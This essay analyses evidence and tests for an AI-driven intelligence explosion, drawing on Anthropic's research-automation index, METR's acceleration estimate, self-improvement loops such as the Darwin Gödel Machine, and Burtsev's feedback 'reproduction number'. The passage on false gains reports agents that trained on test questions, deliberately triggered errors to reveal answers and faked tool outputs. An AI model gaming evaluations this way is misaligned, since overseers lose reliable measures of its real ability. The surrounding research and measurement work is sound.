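More direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale, which Epoch AI devised. The scale runs from level 0, where AI does none of the work, to level 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

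Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家), explains how Anthropic made the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level, so Anthropic's own models graded Claude's contribution.

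Even if the grades are right, the index measures how people and AI divide the work, not how fast it goes. A task can move from level 3 to level 4 without taking less time, and the tasks left to people could still limit the overall speed. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that benchmark scores, the main data available, may not reflect how far companies have automated research or whether that automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. They propose tracking other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

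Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's research decisions with those of the company's researchers, and the model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from about 50% in 2025. The comparison used 129 moments when a researcher was about to go off course, so the human choices were worse than usual. The rise is informative, but 64% doesn't mean that Claude had better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

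In September, OpenAI published data on how often its models finish real internal research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that without human help the models finished tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes only 86% of the time. He puts the length of task they could complete 80% of the time at about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, with July close to the average for the period.

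### Naam's argument

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, uses these figures to argue that an explosion isn't close. He says AI's role in research has grown enormously, but AI systems can still reliably do only short tasks on their own, and progress has not sped up. He estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong. If staff time has a weight of one third, though, their calibration requires it to be 5 times as strong, the bottom of Naam's range.

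Naam also draws a comparison with benchmarks. METR estimated that Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a person three hours. By a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, that task length doubles with every five points on its index, which would give about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Fifteen minutes is a sixteenth of the estimate for Sol. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks are quite different, and some gap is unsurprising because real research tasks often have no clear specification or automatic check.

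The flat result from January to July could hide real progress, because staff probably give better models harder problems of the same length. But the result is still hard to reconcile with a strong feedback loop, which would need AI to carry out long chains of research tasks without human intervention.

The public index supports Naam on the pace. Epoch AI's data to the start of September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. Each doubling of effective computing adds about the same number of points, so a steady rise means that effective computing is growing exponentially, and an acceleration would bend the line upwards. So far the line has hardly bent, even though AI went from writing a little of the companies' code to writing most of it.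 Epoch AI did find that growth became about 90% faster after April 2024, but coding agents arrived later, so they can't be the cause.

METR's time horizon, the length of software task a model can complete half the time, can't settle the question either. According to Anthropic, it has been doubling about every four months, compared with seven months on the earlier trend. But METR could only estimate Mythos Preview's horizon as at least 16 hours, because the model had reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The measure therefore became uninformative in the spring of 2026, when an effect of automation might have started to show.

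Some replies to Naam are about future progress. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research is much like mathematics, where models went from unreliable arithmetic to solving a famous open problem within about three years. If so, AI's contribution to its own improvement could jump similarly. The analogy is weakest for ideas that are expensive to test, such as new architectures. On Naam's side, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has accelerated but every unit of it has cost more. They estimate their own model of the feedback and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

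### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's version of the index about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of it.

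The result depends on models that the public hasn't seen. METR's data included three unreleased models, whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could reasonably see a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos. He argues that this reading no longer holds once the internal models are included. Anthropic's estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Opus 5.5 to 1.7 for Haiku 5.5.

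Naam's claim that the pace had not changed was therefore a fair reading of the public evidence in September, but it is probably wrong about Anthropic. It may still be right about other companies, for which there is no similar investigation.

METR's result gives a second rough estimate of $k$. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Assuming that AI gave no help before October 2025 and that the pace has already settled, $1/(1-k)$ is 1.7 and $k$ is about 0.4, with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 from METR's interval. Neither assumption is quite true, because AI was already helping a little in 2025 and the pace takes years to settle. Correcting either one raises $k$. If productivity also jumped once when staff first adopted good coding agents, this would make the estimate too high, because the jump would speed up progress only temporarily.

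Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models improve, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which means roughly that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. A 1.7-fold effect falls short of that, but the interval extends to 2.4. Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus, published shortly before METR's report, that it "may imminently meet" the definition, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on Hyperdimensional, a blog by an OpenAI employee. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has probably already passed the threshold.

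METR listed several reasons for doubt, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.
- Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster than it is.
- METR considers a wider range of 1.3 to 3 times plausible once it allows for these uncertainties.

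METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It says it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the removals took out most of the evidence that had been most useful for the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes the work harder to verify but argues, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. Hyperdimensional mentions sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who criticized the lack of rigour or argued that Anthropic's spending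 on computing was growing even faster than its capabilities. METR's finding about compute covers training, so more computing for experiments could still explain part of the acceleration, and the 80% is a guess about that.

The staff's own productivity estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR calls them very weak evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In the calibration, $k$ would be 1 if research effort doubled with every 4.5 points on the index. The feedback would therefore be self-sustaining if the reports were accurate and the newer model were less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5. But a company whose staff were really 12 times as productive should be progressing much more than 1.9 times as fast, unless nearly everything else in research is a bottleneck.

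### Repeated gains on a fixed task

Each improvement is visible on a fixed task, whereas company-wide figures combine many cycles and inputs. The best-documented example is a public contest to train NanoGPT to a set standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 7.8 minutes in early November (the tenth record) and just under three minutes in mid-January 2025 (the twentieth).

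Training speed rose by an average of about 21% per record up to the tenth record, and by about 10% per record from the tenth to the twentieth. But the later records came about once a week instead of once every 18 days, so speed rose by about 50% a month, compared with about 40% before. People did the work without an AI feedback loop, and the faster pace probably came from more people joining in.

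METR has tried AI agents on the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' work costs about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and its returns decline much less. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the human cost comes from interviews with contributors.

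A new model can restart the gains. Anthropic gives each of its models the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Such a large improvement suggests that the starting code had a lot of room for improvement, which the code for a leading company's main training run probably doesn't.

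Autoresearch, a loop that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, has an AI agent edit one training script while the agent itself stays fixed. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview by Pratik Bhavsar, the agent changes the script, trains a tiny model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change only if a single score improves. Out of about 700 attempts, it kept 20 changes, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. On average, each kept change cut the time by about 0.6% and took about three hours of computing, counting failed attempts. The improvements also worked on a model twice as deep. However, they did not make the agent better at research, so the loop had no feedback through the researcher.

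The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built in 2025, comes closer to a real cycle because the agent rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and can branch from any of them. Over 80 rounds, it raised its score on a standard software engineering benchmark from 20% to 50%.

| Loop | Rounds | Total gain | Time and cost per round | Was the underlying AI model fixed? |
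|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT records, to January 2025 | 20 records | 15 times faster training | one to a few weeks of human work | people did the research |
| Autoresearch | about 700 attempts, 20 kept | 11% less training time | 5 minutes on one chip | yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 80 | 20% to 50% of tasks solved | about 4 hours and $275 | yes |

The Darwin Gödel Machine's odds of solving a task rose fourfold, or about 1.7% per round on average. Its language model never changed, so the system improved only its scaffold.

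SIA, a 2026 successor, lets an AI choose between rewriting the scaffold and training the model's weights. On a Chinese legal classification task, scaffold changes alone levelled off at 50%, and training the weights raised the result to 70%. In this small example, a second feedback loop raised the limit of the first. HarnessX, another 2026 successor, rewrites the scaffold from records of what went wrong. It improved scores by 14.5% on average, with the largest gains for the weakest models. Both systems were tested on the same tasks they had optimized for, so the gains may not carry over to new work.

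Results are much worse when the AI has to build a whole system. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, which gives an AI one day to build a working agent, only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple baseline written by a human engineer. In PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune a language model on their own, the best result averaged 23% of the human baseline. Of these tests, PostTrainBench is closest to the work in an AI company's cycle, and it gives the least evidence that AI can already run that cycle by itself.

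Some of the measured gains were also false. Agents in PostTrainBench trained on the test questions or downloaded models that others had already tuned. One agent in the Meta-Agent Challenge built a solver that failed on purpose so that the error messages would reveal the answers. The Darwin Gödel Machine faked the output of its tools in some runs, so its developers kept the final checks outside its control. Bhavsar reports that stronger models cheat more often and more subtly. If so, measured gains can continue after real improvement has stopped, and the error grows as the models get better.

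## Tests based on gains per cycle

In Autoresearch and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the AI model doing the research never changed, so neither loop can show whether better models speed up the development of even better ones. A company that uses each new model to help develop the next could keep a similar record, and outsiders could use it to test whether the company's growth is explosive. Several simple tests exist, but each gives the wrong answer for some systems.

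### Three invented companies

The table shows four cycles at three invented companies. Gains are measured in doublings of algorithmic efficiency, so a gain of 0.5 means efficiency rises about 1.4-fold.

| Company | What it recorded | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | gain | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Alder | cycle time in months | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Birch | gain | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
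| Birch | cycle time in months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cedar | gain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cedar | cycle time in months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cedar | chips, compared with cycle 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Alder and Birch keep the same staff and chips throughout, and their engineers still approve every change the AI makes. Cedar has handed all its research to AI, but it doubles its chips every cycle.

Alder's growth per month rises 1.6-fold each cycle because its cycles shorten faster than its gains shrink. If the pattern holds, its efficiency levels off at 32 times the starting level by month 16. Birch's growth has no limit, but its fixed cycle time rules out a singularity.

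Cedar's efficiency doubles every six months. This exponential growth depends on the extra chips. Jones's equation gives the same steady pace for a fully automated company if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1. If Cedar stopped buying chips, each doubling would take about 41% longer than the last.

So Alder and Birch are growing explosively in the broad sense, and Cedar is not. The next table shows their results on five tests.

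| Test | Alder (explosive) | Birch (explosive) | Cedar (not explosive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gain is at least as large as the last | fails | passes | passes |
| Growth per month is rising | passes | passes | fails |
| Doubling time is falling | passes | passes | fails |
| Feedback strength ($k$) is above 1 | passes | passes | fails |
| AI does all the research | fails | fails | passes |

The three tests in the middle get every company right here, but they go wrong elsewhere.

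### Comparing each gain with the last

The first test is the simplest per-cycle criterion. Cedar passes it by buying chips, and Alder fails it because the test ignores cycle time.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion that holds resources fixed. A new system must make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor would need, or a larger one with the same work. The predecessor must also have helped build the new system, and the pattern must continue over several generations. Cedar correctly fails this test because each doubling takes twice as much computing as the one before.

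The computation needed for a gain of fixed size can't keep falling. If one gain takes 100 steps and each later gain takes at least one step fewer than the one before, the number of steps can fall at most 99 times. After that, a system can pass the test only by making larger gains or getting more information to work with.

Some systems that are accelerating also fail the stricter criterion. In the earlier example with a $\lambda$ of 0.6 and a $\beta$ of 0.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last but about 74% more work, because twice as many AI researchers are doing it. Sunehag accepts that progress can speed up while the work per gain rises. A system can also meet the criterion without accelerating. For example, a company could halve the work behind each gain without speeding up if a three-month training run sets the length of its cycle.

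### Growth per month and doubling time

Testing for rising growth per month is the same as testing for falling doubling time if both use the same measure. A company that grows by a quarter of a doubling each month has a doubling time of four months, and neither number can improve without the other.

A company can pass this test without any feedback if it buys chips at an ever faster rate. It can also pass with feedback too weak to sustain an explosion, because progress speeds up for years after $k$ jumps to 0.9.

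The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, behaved similarly. Its growth depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to, which physicists also call $k$. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recounts how the neutron level rose and then levelled off each time the team pulled a control rod out a little further, until $k$ passed 1 and the level kept climbing. Someone who saw only the start of an earlier rise could easily have mistaken it for a self-sustaining reaction.

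A company with feedback above 1 can fail the test if it moves half its research chips to serving customers. With a $\lambda$ of 0.6, its research immediately slows by about a third. Progress then speeds up again from that slower pace, but a record that ended at the switch would show only a slowdown.

Doubling times also depend heavily on the measure. If the measure is average time between mistakes, a system passes the test when that time is approaching infinity, even if the system has learned nothing outside a few routine tasks.

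Birch can fail for a similar reason. Suppose its staff report a score that starts at 10 and rises by 10 points with each doubling of efficiency. Over four cycles, the score rises to 15, 25, 40 and then 60. Its doubling time falls from about 10 months to 8 and then returns to 10, while the doubling time of Birch's efficiency falls from 12 months to 3.

### Full automation

Full automation of AI research is not enough for an explosion, though Cunningham and colleagues note that some people treat it as sufficient. AI does all of Cedar's research, but Cedar's returns to software research ($r$) are only 0.5, so progress would fade without new chips.

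Alder and Birch fail this test because their engineers still approve every change, but the approvals matter only if they delay the work. Burtsev uses the term "operational closure" for the share of AI's potential contribution that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Closure depends on how efficiently human reviewers work and how many of the AI's results pass their tests, so a company with many reviewers can have higher closure than a highly autonomous one.

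### Feedback strength

Feedback strength is the best of the five tests because it measures the cause of the growth as well as its pace. It can still mislead if AI gets better at AI research without getting much better at anything else.

Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the last but adds 30% less to broad capability. Efficiency then grows explosively, with $k$ above 1, but the growth rate of broad capability falls by about 20% with each doubling.

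The test can also miss explosive growth in a group of companies. Suppose three companies each have a feedback strength of 0.8, and a 1% improvement at any one of them also speeds up each of the others by 0.15%, through published ideas, shared software or staff who change jobs. If all three improve by 1%, each gains 0.8% from its own work and 0.3% from its rivals' work, or 1.1% in total. The group's feedback strength is therefore above 1, but this would not be visible in any single company's records.

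In one of Burtsev's illustrations, three companies of this kind do 20% less research than in his reference case but still go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive companies with stronger internal feedback take 6.1 years.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev published a fuller version of the feedback test in September 2026. His reproduction number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder:

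$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the gain in research productivity that a slightly better AI makes possible, $\chi$ is the operational closure, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. Suppose capability rises by 0.01 on a logarithmic scale, or about 1%. If $a$ is 3, research could become 3% more productive. If $\chi$ is 0.5, half of that gain reaches the next system, which leaves 1.5%. If $\sigma$ is 2, research has also become 2% harder. $\mathcal{R}$ is therefore 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the effect of the improvement fades over later cycles. If $\mathcal{R}$ were above 1, the effect would grow.

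If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the feedback gain in Jones's equation is $\lambda$ and the hardening rate is $\beta$, so $\mathcal{R}$ equals $r$.

The formula for $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't include the amount of research a company does. Doubling that research brings in the benefits of better AI twice as fast but also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, so the balance between them stays the same. Progress can therefore be fast below the threshold and slow above it. With no feedback, Burtsev's baseline takes 24 years to get halfway to the limit of capability. Ten times as much research would cut this to 2.4 years, with $\mathcal{R}$ still at zero. A scenario in which $\mathcal{R}$ rises slightly above 1 for part of the way takes 12.9 years.

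When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, the delay $\tau$ before an improvement affects research sets the highest rate at which its effect can grow:

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}$$

With a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement doubles at best every 3.6 years if $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1, every 10 months if it is 1.5, and every 3.8 months if it is 3. Halving the delay halves these times. A system that has only just passed the threshold would be very hard to tell from an ordinary one by its benchmark scores.

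The Chicago reactor shows how much the delay between cycles affects growth. Its $k$ reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them $k$ would have been below 1. Yudkowsky notes that if the other neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

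### A limit and four scenarios

In Burtsev's main model, the rate at which research gets harder grows without bound as capability approaches its limit. This hardening rate is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 when capability is 90% of the way there. The feedback gain stays finite, so $\mathcal{R}$ eventually falls below 1 and amplification stops. A new architecture could raise the limit and start another burst.

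His four scenarios differ only in the feedback gain $a$. He sets the delay at six months and lets closure rise from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves. For illustration, he places artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI, halfway to the limit, and superintelligence 80% of the way.

| Scenario | Feedback gain $a$ | Highest $\mathcal{R}$ | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
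|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 |

These are illustrations, and Burtsev says they are not forecasts. He set the baseline to reach AGI in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys, and chose the values of $a$ to produce different patterns. There are no direct measurements of $a$, closure or the hardening rate to check them against.

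In the smooth scenario, feedback never passes the threshold but still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. In the weak scenario, $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 only between about 11% and 30% of the way to the limit. It falls back below 1 long before AGI arrives, but the company keeps the lead it gained in that period.

### Why no record can settle the question

Ord objects that no finite run of measurements can confirm or exclude a singularity, because the outcome depends on every later cycle, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth in any period. Measurements can settle the question only if we assume a mathematical form for the whole curve.

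Alder's gains, like those in the earlier comparison of two series, are close to a pattern whose total has no limit, 4/4, 4/5, 4/6 and 4/7 (1, 0.8, 0.67 and 0.57 doublings). After four cycles, efficiency would be 7.7 times its starting level on Alder's pattern and 8.2 times on the other. If the length of each cycle kept halving, Alder's efficiency would level off at 32 times its starting level by month 16, while the other pattern would reach a singularity.

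Ord adds that outcomes near the borderline are extremely sensitive to small differences, and measurements of AI capability are rough. The problem applies to Birch too, because four six-month cycles don't prove that the fifth will also take six months.

Understanding the mechanism can justify an assumption about the form of growth. Fermi calculated in advance roughly how many layers of uranium would make the reactor self-sustaining, because he understood how neutrons behave. Yudkowsky argues that relying on past neutron readings alone would have been dangerous. He also says that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium, so assumptions about AI growth have much weaker support.

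### Why measuring still helps

A record of past gains can still support predictions that later cycles will test. If gains keep shrinking by the same percentage, two of them are enough to calculate the total they approach. Alder's first two gains imply a total of five doublings. Its next gain should then be 0.41 doublings, while the pattern without a limit predicts 0.50. The company could distinguish the two patterns after one more cycle if it could measure gains to within about 10%.

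Yudkowsky sketches, without endorsing, a pessimistic argument that would be easy to test this way. Suppose the gain from an amount of work $w$ is only $\log w$, and the AI adds each gain to the work it can do next. Starting from 1,000 units of work, the total gain goes from 6.908 to 6.915 and then barely changes, because each addition is about a thousandth of the one before. Measuring the first two additions would be enough to show that the total was close to its limit.

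Feedback strength is also useful for near-term forecasts. Ord accepts a value above 1 over some range of capability as limited evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as evidence against it. Suppose a fully automated company estimates $k$ at 1.5, with a $\beta$ of 0.4, but the true value is 1. It will expect a pace 15% faster after one more doubling of efficiency and four times as fast after ten, though the pace won't actually change. Because the error is modest at first, a rough estimate may be good enough for a government that wants to know how much faster AI will improve in the next few months.

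### What a company should record

A usable record has to name its measure of capability and use the same one throughout. Burtsev suggests measuring the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks at a fixed error rate and fixed prices. On other measures, Alder's gains might be shrinking only because its score was near 100%, and Birch's might be growing only because it rarely made mistakes on a few routine tasks. Cedar's exponential growth would be a straight line on a logarithmic index.

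The second item is cycle time. If cycle time is left out, Alder's growth seems to be slowing. Given Birch's cycle times, its growth can't reach infinity unless the cycles get much shorter.

Labour and compute matter most for Cedar, whose gains look sustainable until its chip use is counted. Sunehag recommends counting human and machine work separately, because one can fall while the other rises. Suppose a gain requires 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of chip time, and the company can supply 100 and 500,000 of these hours a day. The researchers need ten days and the chips only two, so the gain takes at least ten days. If AI then cuts the researchers' work to 200 hours but raises chip time by half, to 1.5 million hours, the next gain could take as little as three days. Cutting human work further won't shorten that, because the chips are now the bottleneck.

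The last item is any contribution from outside the loop. Suppose Birch had bought better training data every cycle, and the data accounted for 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 doublings. The loop itself would then have produced 0.5 doublings every cycle, which is only steady growth. For Cedar, it matters whether investors or sales of its improving models paid for the chips. If sales did, the chips belong to the loop, and the steady doublings could continue without investors.

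The next table shows how the verdicts change as the record gets fuller.

| What the record includes | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains on an unnamed measure | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| Gains in efficiency | fading | explosive | exponential |
| Cycle times as well | explosive, with a limit if the pattern holds | explosive, with no singularity at this cycle time | exponential |
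| Labour and compute as well | explosive on fixed inputs | explosive on fixed inputs | fading once the chips stop growing |
| Outside contributions as well | fading, if outside contractors made the cycles shorter | exponential, if bought data added the extra gains | exponential without outside help, if sales paid for the chips |

AI companies publish few of these figures. Cunningham and colleagues consider three gaps the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on measuring automation, also propose tracking how researchers spend their time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends recording AI's share of tasks, such as coding experiments,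 alongside the growth of effective compute. Comparing the two would show whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

Outside contributions will probably be the hardest item to record. Sunehag reports that GitHub, where programmers store and share code, counted 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Companies train their models on some of this code, which AI agents now help write. A company will therefore underestimate the feedback if it counts all of the code as outside help, and overestimate it if it counts all of the code as its own.
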